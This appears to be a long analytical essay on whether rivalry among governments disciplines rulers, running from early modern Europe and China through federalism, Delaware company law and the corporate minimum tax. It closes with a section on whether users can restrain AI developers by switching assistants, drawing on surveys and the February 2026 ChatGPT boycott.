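In the model, a continent is a line of length 1, with people spread evenly along it. Each ruler chooses a site for his capital and the size of his army. An army of size M costs θM² and has strength M − βt² at distance t from the capital, so β measures how fast armies weaken with distance. If the rulers leave too many people unprotected, a revolution follows. Against a severe threat from one side, an empire does better than two smaller states, because it can spend the whole continent's revenue on defending one frontier, while a small state on that side might go bankrupt.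 Against threats from both ends, the empire has to defend two distant frontiers from one centre. Two states can defend those frontiers more cheaply if armies weaken quickly with distance.

Rival states also arm against each other, and a simplified case shows what this costs. Fix the two capitals a distance d apart, placed symmetrically, and let y be the tax revenue of the whole continent. The border lies where the two armies are equally strong. One more unit of army moves it by 1/(2βd), which brings in extra revenue of y/(2βd), and costs 2θM. Each ruler therefore enlarges his army until

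M = y / (4θβd).

With y, θ and β all equal to 1 and d equal to 0.5, each army has a size of 0.5 and costs 0.25, which is half of what each ruler collects. The border is still in the middle, and an empire with no outside enemy would spend nothing on an army.

Ko and colleagues also predict that taxes will be lower in an empire facing a threat from one side. Keeping taxes low so that unprotected subjects don't revolt may cost an emperor less than defending everyone. Rival kings already have armies big enough to protect most people, so they have less need to keep taxes low to prevent a revolt.

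This is the opposite of what Brennan and Buchanan expected from competition between governments. The difference is that people in Ko and colleagues' model cannot move. Kings compete for land and gain the people who live on it. A king who wants his neighbour's province needs soldiers, so he raises taxes to pay for them. If he wanted his neighbour's weavers to move to his kingdom, he would have to offer them something.

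The tax records fit the prediction. Ko and colleagues compare revenue per head, in grams of silver:

| | 1700 | 1750 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | 210.6 | 189.4 | 228.2 |
| England | 91.9 | 109.1 | 172.3 |
| France | 43.5 | 48.7 | 77.6 |
| Spain | 28.6 | 46.2 | 59.0 |
| European average | 52.1 | 58.0 | 77.3 |
| China | 10.4 | 11.8 | 9.2 |

The average also includes Venice, Austria, Russia, Prussia and Poland-Lithuania. Silver may have been worth more in China, so Ko and colleagues also compared taxes with the cost of bare subsistence in 1750. Taxes came to 27% of that cost in Europe and 6% in China. Part of the increase in Europe came from central governments replacing feudal dues, local taxes and church tithes with taxes of their own.

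These figures are evidence against any simple claim that rivalry among states keeps taxes down, but they don't show that European rulers abused their power more. The Dutch and the English paid the most, and they had representative assemblies with real control over taxation. France had no national assembly between 1614 and 1789, and in 1750 it raised less than half as much tax per head as England. Perhaps people accepted heavier taxes when they had some say in how the government spent them. Hirschman calls this kind of influence voice, and the table doesn't show how much the possibility of exit also mattered.

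War is harder to count for or against division. States fought each other more often in Europe than in China, but the worst wars were Chinese. Ko and colleagues count two wars in Europe and five in China before 1750 that each killed more than five million people, though they warn that all such numbers are speculative. When an empire fell, its whole territory could fall into disorder at once. One historian they cite estimates that China lost about 30 million people, a third of its population, between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol conquest and its aftermath. In Ko and colleagues' model, rival rulers protect at least as much of the continent as an empire would, because competing for land can drive them to build bigger armies than they need against invaders. So division may have limited the damage when any one government failed, even where it did not restrain rulers.

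### Taking away the right to leave

Most Europeans were peasants with no bills of exchange. For them, leaving meant finding another lord who had land and needed workers. *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), by the economist Evsey Domar, explains why peasants could become serfs where workers were scarce and land was plentiful, even though competition among landlords might be expected to help peasants most in those places.

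In a country with enough good land, a peasant family might be able to grow 10 sacks of grain wherever it settles and need 6 to live. If a landlord lets the family keep 7, his neighbour can offer 8 and still make 2, and the bidding goes on until the family keeps nearly all 10. Being able to leave protects the family about as well as it could, but a landlord who does no farming himself now gets almost nothing from owning land.

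If the government forbids peasants to move, landlords stop bidding for them. The landlord can leave each family its 6 sacks and take 4. On an estate with 50 families that is 200 sacks a year, so it is worth spending a good part of it on guards, hunting down runaways and lobbying for the law. He gains more by keeping the peasants when their prospects elsewhere are better.

Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can exist together, but not all three. Free peasants on free land become family farmers, as in the northern United States. Where land is free, landowners who want to live off it have to stop workers from leaving, as they did in Russia and in the slave states of the American South. Once a growing population has filled the land, peasants bid against each other for plots, so landlords can live on rent from free tenants and have less use for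 serfdom.

Russia was his main example. In the sixteenth century the tsars were fighting on several frontiers and paid their cavalrymen with estates, which were worth little without peasants to work them. Ivan IV's conquest of Kazan and Astrakhan in the 1550s opened up land to the south and east, and many peasants moved there from the centre of the country. Great landowners and monasteries lured away others with loans and better terms. The cavalrymen lost most from this competition and petitioned the government to end it. A law code of 1497 had allowed peasants to leave in the weeks around St George's Day, in late autumn, once they had paid their dues. In the 1580s the government began to suspend this right in what it called forbidden years. The code of 1649 made the ban permanent and abolished the time limit for recovering runaways.

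Rivalry thus helped bring about serfdom. The tsar needed cavalrymen to fight other states, and the cavalrymen, who were landlords competing for workers, needed a ban on peasants leaving. The landlords couldn't have stopped the bidding on their own, because each had a reason to keep luring away the others' workers. They needed a ruler to enforce an agreement not to compete.

Domar's theory explains why landlords want to tie down their workers, but it doesn't predict whether they will succeed, because he took the government's decision as given. The hardest case for his theory was England after the Black Death of 1348, which killed perhaps a third of the population or more. Land became plentiful and workers scarce, so serfdom should have grown harsher. Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level and punish workers who left their employers early. But landlords kept hiring each other's workers,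 and serfdom died out over the next two centuries. One likely reason is that the English crown had less need than the tsar to reward soldiers with peasants, or less power to catch peasants who ran away.

The division of eastern Europe among several states did not protect its peasants either. Between the late fifteenth and the seventeenth century, lords in Poland, Brandenburg, Bohemia and Hungary restricted their peasants' movement, as the Russians did, even though their rulers were often at war with one another. A peasant who fled from one of these countries to another was likely to find a lord with the same powers. Competition between states restrains landlords only if some state treats newcomers better, and in much of the region none did.

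### What a comparison of continents can prove

China and Europe differed in more than the number of their governments. Ko and colleagues mention the Catholic Church, which competed with kings for authority, and the Chinese examination system, which trained officials loyal to the empire. Either could have affected how rulers treated their subjects, and two cases are too few to separate these influences from the effect of rivalry among states. Running a simulation 30 times doesn't add cases, because each run uses the same assumptions about the same map.

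Timing is another difficulty. Western Europe was divided from the fifth century onwards, yet China had the more developed economy for much of the next thousand years. Political division that had lasted 1,300 years can't by itself explain a change that came in the eighteenth century, though it may have been necessary for it.

Fragmentation had very different results elsewhere. Rival kingdoms fought over China for more than 250 years before 221 BCE. Several tightened their hold on the population by introducing conscription and registering land, and the competition ended when one of them, Qin, conquered the rest. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues contrast Europe's medium-sized states with the many tiny, fragile ones of Southeast Asia, and report the view that the European pattern was the one that mattered. That view may well be right, but adding a condition about size after looking at the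 failures makes the thesis harder to refute, and Europe is almost the only example that meets that condition.

Counterexamples are enough to reject the strongest versions of the thesis. Serfdom in eastern Europe shows that rivalry among states doesn't always protect people who want to leave, and the tax figures show that it doesn't always make government cheaper. The cases of Hobbes and Galileo show that censorship sometimes failed because a censor's authority ended at the border. These examples don't establish how much rivalry restrained rulers on average.

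To test whether rivalry restrained rulers, one would want to follow the same rulers over time and see whether they confiscated less, or banned fewer books, when it became easier for their subjects to leave. Ko and colleagues used a similar approach to study how nomad attacks related to Chinese unity. Using records for each decade from 220 BCE to 1839, they found that one more attack in a decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point increase in the long-run probability that China was unified. They could not do the same for Europe because the available counts of states come only once a century.

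## Does competition among governments discipline them today?

Economists can track present-day governments from year to year, which historians mostly can't do for the governments of early modern Europe. Much of the economists' evidence comes from federations, whose states or provinces have their own powers but usually share a currency and a supreme court.

### Five conditions for a federation that protects markets

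Investors have the same worry about a strong government that Madison had. If it can enforce their contracts, it can also take their money. The political scientist Barry Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that federalism had been critical to limiting this danger in England and the United States. Montinola, Qian and Weingast (1995), in *Federalism, Chinese Style*, applied the idea to China, and set out five conditions for what they call market-preserving federalism:

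1. There are several levels of government, each autonomous within its own sphere.
2. The regional governments have the main authority over their own economies.
3. The national government keeps goods, capital and workers free to move between regions.
4. Every government faces a hard budget constraint, meaning that it can't count on a bailout or borrow without limit.
5. The national government can't take the regions' powers back on its own, or change them under pressure from the regions.

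Competition between regions disciplines their governments, and the conditions serve to preserve that competition. A province that can close its borders has captive firms and becomes, in effect, a small national government. If the central government covers every deficit, a province loses little when its firms leave. Qian and Roland (1996) point out in *Federalism and the Soft Budget Constraint* that competition can itself harden budget constraints. Money that a province spends on rescuing a failing factory is no longer available for attracting a new one.

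Few federations meet all five conditions. In *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism*, Weingast (2007) faults India for its internal trade barriers and Mexico for leaving its states little authority during much of the late twentieth century. The theory also requires a national government strong enough to police the common market but unable to abuse that strength, and competition among provinces does not help produce one.

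In the 1980s, China had no independent courts and little commercial law to protect investors, yet its economy grew by about 9% a year. Montinola and colleagues attribute this growth to competition among local governments. From 1980, the central government signed contracts that let provinces keep the revenue left after they handed over an agreed sum or share. Under the contracts of 1988 to 1993, 19 of 35 provinces and cities kept all additional local revenue they raised, so if they attracted a factory, they also got the taxes. Jin, Qian and Weingast (2004), in *Regional Decentralization and Fiscal Incentives*, found that private and other non-state business developed faster in provinces whose contracts let them keep more of each additional yuan.

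The most persuasive evidence comes from a comparison within China. Township and village governments owned firms but could not set up trade barriers and had no access to the state banks. In 1989 about three million of their firms went bankrupt or changed hands, while the state bailed out almost every loss-making state-owned enterprise. By the end of 1993 the township and village firms produced 30% of China's industrial output. These firms were also smaller and newer than the state's factories, so competition and hard budgets may not fully explain their success.

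Higher-level governments protected themselves from competition. Nearly every province had its own car factory, and in 1992 China's 126 or more assembly plants made an average of about 10,000 vehicles each. In 1985 Jiangxi province freed its trade in hogs, and farmers began selling to richer provinces nearby, where prices were much higher. The provincial government responded as the Russian landlords had, by restricting exit. It put tax offices on its border, county and township governments did the same, and hog production fell sharply.

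Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman raised a more basic objection in *Does Federalism Preserve Markets?* (1997). They argued that "under a range of plausible conditions" federations will not behave as Weingast predicts, and that moving more power to the regions may then reduce efficiency (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Market-preserving federalism*). Competition rewards a local ruler for preserving markets only if he gains from local growth. He may gain more by protecting a supporter's factory or handing out public jobs, and the people who keep him in office may own land and businesses that can't move.

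Chinese officials had a career motive too, because their superiors decide whom to promote. Lu and Landry (2014) found in *Show Me the Money* that county officials who want promotion collect more revenue to impress their superiors. Taxes therefore rise with the number of rivals, until there are so many that the weaker candidates stop trying. Officials competing for a superior's approval can thus raise taxes, as kings competing for land did, whereas officials competing for mobile firms would lower them.

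Chinese firms, workers and local treasuries gained from the growth of these years. Montinola and colleagues state that the system gave individuals no political rights. It also did not bind the central government for long. In 1994 the central government replaced the contracts with a new tax system and raised its own share of revenue from under a quarter to more than half.

### Do divided governments tax less?

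If the Leviathan formula describes real governments, splitting a country's taxing power among many competing regions should make its public sector smaller. Wallace Oates tested this in *Searching for Leviathan* (1985) by comparing 43 countries and, separately, the American states. He found no reliable sign that the more centralised ones had larger governments relative to their economies.

Later researchers thought that he had lumped together two kinds of decentralisation. A regional government that funds its schools from its own taxes risks losing taxpayers, while one that relies on central grants has little such worry and a strong incentive to spend freely, since people elsewhere pay most of the bill. Brennan and Buchanan would have called the grants a cartel, because the central government collects one tax for everybody and shares out the proceeds. Rodden separated the two kinds in *Reviving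 Leviathan* (2003) and found that government grew faster where regions depended on grants and more slowly where they raised their own money. *Decentralization as a constraint to Leviathan*, which follows countries over time and separates lasting effects from temporary ones, also reports that government shrinks in the long run when regions raise more of their own revenue.

Other studies did not find this effect, and economists have not reached a consensus. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because voters who distrust government may choose both local taxation and low taxes. And the kind of competition Brennan and Buchanan described may be fairly uncommon. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) report that between 2016 and 2019, governments below the national level collected on average 20% of taxes in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 13% elsewhere.

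Even a firm result on how competition affects the size of government would not show who gained. A government can shrink because officials stopped putting relatives on the payroll or because they closed a clinic, so the size of the public sector, though easy to measure, is a poor indicator of abuse.

### When poor places stop competing

People who welcome competition for capital and people who fear it generally agree that it disciplines governments. Cai and Treisman (2005), in *Does Competition for Capital Discipline Governments?*, argue that both camps rely on models in which all the competitors start out equal. Their own model has many regions, some of which are better endowed, perhaps with a port, minerals or educated workers. A region's output is

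F = A × k^a × I^b,

where A measures its endowments, k is the capital invested there, and I is what its government spends on infrastructure. Infrastructure means anything costly that makes capital more productive, including roads, schools and courts that protect property. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to less than 1. Governments decide on I, and then investors decide where to put their money. A government spends the rest of its budget on consumption, which can be public services that don't raise output or perks for the officials.

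If capital can't move, a government spends on infrastructure until another dollar would be worth more elsewhere in its budget. Once capital can move, infrastructure also attracts investors, so each dollar spent on it brings a larger return. A region that ended up with the same amount of capital as before would multiply its infrastructure spending by [1/(1 − a)]^(1/(1 − b)). Cai and Treisman call this the competition effect, and both camps have it in mind.

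But the capital doesn't stay the same. Investors move their money until the return after tax is equal everywhere, and the well-endowed regions then have

(A_rich / A_poor)^(1/(1 − a − b))

times as much capital each as the poorly endowed ones. As capital leaves a poor region, its government has less reason to build roads, because fewer factories would use them. This is the polarisation effect.

To see which effect wins, let a and b both be one-third. Suppose there are as many rich regions as poor ones, and that all had the same capital before it could move. The competition effect alone would then raise infrastructure spending by 84%. The table shows what happens as the gap in endowments widens:

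| Endowment of rich regions relative to poor ones | Share of all capital in poor regions | Infrastructure in poor regions, compared with immobile capital | Infrastructure in rich regions, compared with immobile capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 50% | +84% | +84% |
| 1.5 | 23% | +24% | +128% |
| 2 | 11% | −13% | +145% |
| 3 | 4% | −51% | +155% |

With these numbers, competition improves both kinds of region as long as the gap is below about 1.8. Above that, the poor regions spend less on infrastructure than they would if nobody could take money out. A threat to leave restrains a government only when good conduct would persuade people to stay. The poor regions' governments know that most of the capital will leave whatever they do, so they have little to lose by neglecting investors.

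Cai and Treisman illustrate the model with Russia, where private capital could move fairly freely among the 89 regions after 1991. They scored each region's initial endowments based on its raw materials, education, roads and distance from Berlin or Tokyo. Regions with higher scores later spent a larger share of their budgets on transport, communications and market institutions. The correlation was 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match, but it falls to 0.27 without Moscow and St Petersburg. Remote regions such as Tyva and Kalmykia spent almost nothing on market development, and their residents' savings flowed out. In sub-Saharan Africa, private capital inflows fell from 3.9% of national product in 1975–1982 to 1.8% in 1990–1998, although many governments had lifted their capital controls. The share of roads that were paved also fell during the 1990s.

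The paper fairly calls these illustrations only suggestive. They show that poor places did worse than rich ones, but neither case tests the model's more surprising claim that poor places did worse than they would have with immobile capital. Debt, war and falling commodity prices hurt African governments in the same decades.

The people of a poor region also don't necessarily lose when its government stops courting investors. They lose if officials pocket the money saved, but some residents may prefer to see it spent on parks and pensions, even though the region will be poorer. In the rich regions, better infrastructure benefits owners of capital and workers whose output rises with it.

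Competition may not discipline governments as hoped, even when they compete as equals. Cai and Treisman describe a model by Timothy Besley and Michael Smart in which competition for capital is most likely to help voters when officials are already benevolent rather than predatory. This is nearly the opposite of what Brennan and Buchanan expected. In Blouin, Ghosal and Mukand's (2022) analysis, the threat of sudden capital flight can improve governance, but it can also "overdiscipline" a government.

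Cai and Treisman suggest that a central government might pay for infrastructure in its poorer regions, to bring them close enough to the others for competition to start working. That requires a centre that can collect taxes and enforce its rules. Their earlier paper, *State corroding federalism* (Cai and Treisman, 2004), argues that regional competition may weaken this ability, because a region can attract firms by protecting them from the central government's tax collectors, courts and regulators. The firm gains, and so may the region, but everyone who relied on the central rules loses.

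### Comparison without departure

In Besley and Case's model, voters judge politicians by comparing them with those in neighbouring states, so nobody has to move. Suppose a governor raises taxes by $200 per person and says that the cost of medical care has gone up. Voters can't check the state's accounts, but they can compare its taxes with those of a neighbouring state that buys the same medical care. If that state has also raised taxes by $200, the explanation is believable. If it hasn't, the governor is probably wasteful or corrupt.

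They tested the model on American states from 1960 to 1988. Governors who raised taxes were more likely to lose their jobs, but less so if neighbouring states had also raised theirs. Governors also tended to change taxes in the same direction as their neighbours, but only if term limits allowed them to stand for re-election. This helps to distinguish the effect of voters comparing states from the effect of taxpayers leaving them. A governor in his last term still loses taxpayers if his state becomes expensive, so fear of departures should have affected him too.

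Such findings depend on separating imitation from coincidence, since a recession can push taxes in the same direction across a group of states. Teemu Lyytikäinen found a cleaner test in Finland, where the national government raised the minimum property tax rate and forced some municipalities to increase theirs. He reported in 2012 that neighbouring municipalities did not change their rates in response, although the usual statistical methods, applied to the same municipalities, suggested that they would. Finnish voters may give little attention to property tax, but the result is still a reason for caution about the many studies that use those methods.

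When yardstick competition works, it benefits voters, including those who could never afford to move. But voters can be misled if neighbouring governments are all as wasteful as their own, or if a governor keeps taxes down by putting off bridge repairs.

### The market for company law

An American company can choose which state's law governs the relations between its managers and its shareholders, even if it does no business there. Changing states requires a board proposal, usually a shareholder vote, and some paperwork. No factory or employee has to move, so leaving a state is about as easy as it could be. About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies have chosen Delaware. This small state gets roughly a fifth of its general revenue from the taxes companies pay to be incorporated there.

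William Cary, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that competition among states for incorporation fees had started a race to the bottom. Managers decide where to incorporate, so a state that wants the fees has to please them. Delaware did so with laws and court decisions that made it easier for managers to enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense. Cary wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

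Ralph Winter answered in 1977 that managers also need investors, who can't choose which state's law governs a company but can refuse to buy its shares. If Delaware let managers rob shareholders, its companies would earn less for their investors, who would pay less for the shares. Raising money would then cost more, and an outsider could buy a company cheaply and dismiss its managers. Winter concluded that managers who want to keep their jobs will pick a state whose law makes the company worth more.

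Roberta Romano, the best-known defender of the system, found in 1985 that share prices tended to rise around the time companies announced a move, mostly to Delaware. She also argued that Delaware in particular could be trusted not to let its law deteriorate, because it depends so heavily on company fees. That dependence disciplines Delaware only to the extent that the people who decide whether a company leaves have good judgment.

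The evidence since then has not settled the matter. Companies often change their state of incorporation as part of a larger plan, such as a series of acquisitions, so a rise in the share price may reflect the plan rather than the new state's law. Robert Daines reported in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than comparable companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996, but Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the difference disappeared in later years. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2002 that most other states earn too little from company charters to bother competing for them.

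Takeover law is the weakest part of Winter's case. He relied on the threat of hostile takeovers to discipline managers, but in the 1980s most states passed laws, at managers' request, that made such takeovers harder. Romano regarded these laws as an exception to her generally favourable view of competition among states, while Lucian Bebchuk took them as a sign of what that competition produces whenever the interests of managers and shareholders conflict.

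A recent dispute shows how the threat of companies leaving can influence a state's laws. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled a pay package worth about $56 billion for Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, because the board that approved it had not been independent enough of him. Musk urged companies to leave Delaware, and that June Tesla's shareholders voted to move its legal home to Texas. After several other companies left or considered leaving, Delaware's legislature changed the law in March 2025. The new law made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals between a company and the person who controls it, and limited the documents they can demand before suing. Texas went further two months later and allowed companies to bar such lawsuits by shareholders with less than 3% of the shares. Delaware's highest court restored Musk's pay in December 2025.

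Some lawyers thought the Delaware judges had become unpredictable and the legislature was right to correct them. If they were right, competition corrected an overseer's mistake. But the people who threatened to leave were the ones the courts were overseeing, and small shareholders could threaten only to sell their shares. Controlling shareholders clearly gained from the 2025 laws. Delaware's treasury kept its income, and it is too early to tell what other investors have lost.

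### Corporate tax and the attempt at a floor

Company profits are among the most mobile things a government can tax. In the early 1980s the average corporate tax rate in OECD countries was above 40%; it is now about 24%. Razin and Sadka, in *Capital Income Taxation in the Globalized World*, attribute much of the downward pressure on capital taxes to competition. They say this competition was perhaps strongest in the 15 countries that then made up the European Union, after the single market of 1992 made it easier to move capital among them. Ten countries joined in 2004 and added to the pressure.

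Governments have competed to lower corporate tax rates, but their revenue hasn't fallen in proportion. Corporate tax brings in a somewhat larger share of national income in the average OECD country than it did in the 1980s, partly because governments abolished deductions when they cut rates and partly because profits grew. Ireland, which has charged 12.5% on most company profits since 2003, collects a great deal of money from foreign firms that report their profits there.

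Companies often move their profits to another country without moving their business. A drug company, for example, can sell its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then have its other subsidiaries pay to use them. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that multinational companies shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. A haven can attract these profits without governing better than other countries. It can tax them very lightly because it provides hardly any of the roads, schools and courts that the companies use.

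The owners of mobile firms gained most directly, but others gained too. In a 2016 paper on tax cuts by American states, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Owen Zidar estimated that about 40% of the benefit went to firm owners, 30 to 35% to workers, and the rest to landowners. Citizens who own no shares may therefore gain something from lower rates through wages, but they also pay if the government replaces the lost revenue by taxing people who can't leave.

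In October 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. Its designers tried to remove the reason for countries to undercut each other's tax rates. If a company reports $100 million of profit in a haven that charges 5%, the country where the company has its headquarters can collect the missing $10 million. If that country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The company pays $15 million either way, so the haven has no reason to charge only $5 million when it could collect the full amount itself. The European Union, Britain, Japan and others began applying the rules in 2024.

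The agreement has a large gap for American companies. President Trump withdrew American support in January 2025, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. The other members of the G7 group of rich countries conceded that June. In January 2026 the wider group of countries behind the agreement exempted companies with American headquarters from its two main collection rules, reasoning that the United States has its own minimum taxes. A haven can still charge an American company's local subsidiary the full 15%, but if it doesn't, no other country can use those rules to collect the difference.

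Brennan and Buchanan would have seen the minimum tax as a cartel of governments, formed to tax more than competition allowed. Its supporters see it as a way to keep paying for services that voters want. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the agreement doesn't control how governments spend the money. The agreement also leaves them some room to compete. Companies can exclude from the top-up tax an amount of profit based on their local payroll and physical assets, so a government can still attract a factory or data centre with a tax break, though it can no longer gain much by attracting a patent.

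## Can users restrain an AI developer by switching?

A chatbot user can switch to another assistant with an e-mail address and a few minutes, while an American company needs a board proposal and usually a shareholder vote to move its incorporation out of Delaware. Few power holders are as easy to leave as a chatbot company, but that alone doesn't ensure that the company treats its users well. Many users have put a lot of time and effort into one assistant by the time they have a reason to leave it, and some never learn that they have a reason.

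### Trying a second assistant and relying on it

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou weighted their answers to match the age and education of American AI users generally. A person's main assistant is the one that handles most of her tasks.

| Assistant | Used it in the past month | Main assistant |
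|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 86% | 58% |
| Gemini (Google) | 77% | 25% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 35% | 4% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 34% | 7% |

The middle column adds up to far more than 100%, and at least 63% of these people must have used both ChatGPT and Gemini within the same month. Most users therefore already know an alternative. Fewer depend on having a choice, since about 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task, such as coding and personal advice.

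Users seemed to switch models more readily in a survey from late 2025. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that 82.4% of 170 active users had used two or more models in the past six months, and concluded that switching costs were negligible. They recruited people through Reddit forums about technology and through professional networks. Almost 80% of their respondents used a chatbot daily, and more than a quarter were software developers. People who read forums about AI hear about new models, enjoy trying them and know how to reconnect their tools afterwards. Such a survey is unlikely to reach people who started using ChatGPT two years ago and haven't thought about alternatives since, though they may find it hardest to leave.

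The two surveys also count different things, which may explain more of the gap than the sampling does. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, about the same share as in the forum sample. The figure falls to 43% only when she counts the assistants people rely on. Neither survey measured how hard it is to switch.

Using several services makes it easier to leave one, but it also lets people leave only partly. A translator who moves her translation work to Claude but keeps using ChatGPT for recipes still counts as a weekly ChatGPT user. OpenAI may not notice a problem, let alone identify it.

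Awan and colleagues also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would take a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and 15% would stop using AI tools. If they all did as they said, OpenAI would collect 1.25 × 44%, or 55%, of its old revenue from those who kept their plan, plus whatever those on a cheaper plan paid. A company that believed these answers would not raise its price by 25%. But people often say in surveys that they will cancel and then don't, so the answers are probably an upper limit on how many would leave.

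About two-thirds of the ChatGPT users in Zou's survey don't pay. When one of them leaves, OpenAI loses no subscription and saves the cost of answering their prompts. Advertising is making the company depend more on its free users, but it also gives the company a new reason to use what they type. OpenAI reported that a trial of advertisements reached more than $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks.

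### What privacy is worth to people who can see it

Zou ran an experiment to find out what would make people change plans. Each person made six choices between two imaginary assistants, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price and in whether staff read the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. She assumed that a plan's appeal is

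U = r × Review + t × Training + a × Ads + p × Price + chance,

where the first three variables are 1 if the plan has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The choices people make reveal r, t, a and p. Dividing r by p then gives the price increase that would put people off as much as human review does.

That came to $11.20 a month for human review, $6.46 for sponsored answers and $2.97 for training. For highly sensitive tasks, the figure for human review rose to $15.24. On these numbers, a company that quietly let its staff read conversations would harm its customers more than an $11 monthly price increase would.

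No one actually paid, so the amounts are more useful as a ranking than as prices. The experiment also told respondents whether an assistant trained on their conversations. Roughly 60% did not know this about their own assistant, although more than 80% were worried about how companies use their conversations. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

Zou, who works at the marketing technology company Profound, concludes that people lack information rather than concern. Those who knew their assistant's training policy used 0.34 more protective tools, out of five, than similar people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools. The causation could run the other way, though, if people who already guard their privacy are more likely to look up the policy.

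### What a user leaves behind

After a year of use, an assistant may have stored the names of the translator's clients, her preferred terms and the tone each client likes. It may also hold her files, send scheduled reminders and have permission to act in her e-mail and calendar. Without this setup, an equally good rival may be less useful to her on the first day. The setup also tends to grow. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows people using ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task the longer they have had it.

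Let S be the one-time cost of moving, b what she gains from the rival each month, and T the number of months she expects to stay there. It pays to move if

b × T > S.

Suppose moving takes five hours, which she values at $20 each, so S is $100, and she looks a year ahead. If her present supplier starts letting staff read her conversations and a rival doesn't, leaving is worth 12 × $11.20 = $134 to her, and she goes. If it only starts training on them, leaving is worth 12 × $2.97 = $36, and she stays. A developer that understood this would train on her conversations rather than let staff read them. If moving took only one hour, S would be $20 and she would leave in either case.

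That is why a tool for importing memory can matter even to people who never use it. Anthropic promoted one for Claude in early March 2026, just as many ChatGPT users were looking for an alternative. The user pastes a request supplied by the tool into her old assistant, which writes out what it remembers about her, and she pastes the answer into Claude. This is quick and needs no agreement between the companies. But it moves only what the old assistant writes down, so she still has to transfer her files and give Claude access to her e-mail. It also works only as long as the old developer lets its model answer such requests.

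Data protection law gives users only limited help in switching. Article 20 of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to receive the data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form. European regulators read this as including data a service observes, such as search history, but not data it infers. A translator could therefore demand her conversations with an AI assistant, but not necessarily the assistant's inference that she is careless with deadlines. California's privacy law, the CCPA, also lets people request their data in a portable format.

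Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop on personal memory, concludes that the technical means to make these rights useful don't yet exist at scale. Each company stores memory in its own way, and a rival that receives ten thousand old conversations still has to work out which preferences are current and which were temporary. The workshop called for a common format that separates what users have declared from what a model has guessed, and records when each item was last true. It also noted that the companies best placed to build such a system gain most from keeping memory in their own products. A smaller developer gains from making memory easy to move, which fits the timing of Anthropic's import tool.

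### The boycott of February 2026

On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours later (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026), and some of its users called for a boycott.

Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) also reports that Claude reached first place in the US App Store that Saturday. On Monday, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

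A jump in a daily rate shows that something upset people, but not how many of them left. If 1 user in 1,000 removes the app on an ordinary day, about 4 in 1,000 did so that Saturday. If the ordinary figure is 1 in 10,000, the same 295% rise means a loss a tenth as large. Lee doesn't give the ordinary figure. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people who delete it can still use the website.

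Her other figures suggest a modest loss. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but people who use it for work or study may well open it less at weekends. Daily users were down 2% from the previous week. Visits to the website were down 17%, but by the dates she gives, that compares a Sunday with a Monday, 23 February.

Claude could overtake ChatGPT in downloads without taking many of its users because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large. If 1% of that audience had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. The App Store chart also reflects recent downloads rather than how many people use an app, and 9to5Mac later described Claude's time at the top as brief.

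OpenAI's worldwide totals show no lasting damage. On the day of the agreement, eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) put ChatGPT at about 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, and OpenAI gave similar figures some weeks later. OpenAI announced a billion weekly users in August, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. By early December, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying customers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The count of paying customers includes business accounts, and the comparable figure in February was about 59 million.

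These totals could hide a loss in the United States, and they don't show how many people left and came back. Growth might also have been faster without the boycott. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI reached the milestone seven months later than planned. But the same report dates the slowdown to the autumn of 2025, when users disliked a new model and competitors were improving.

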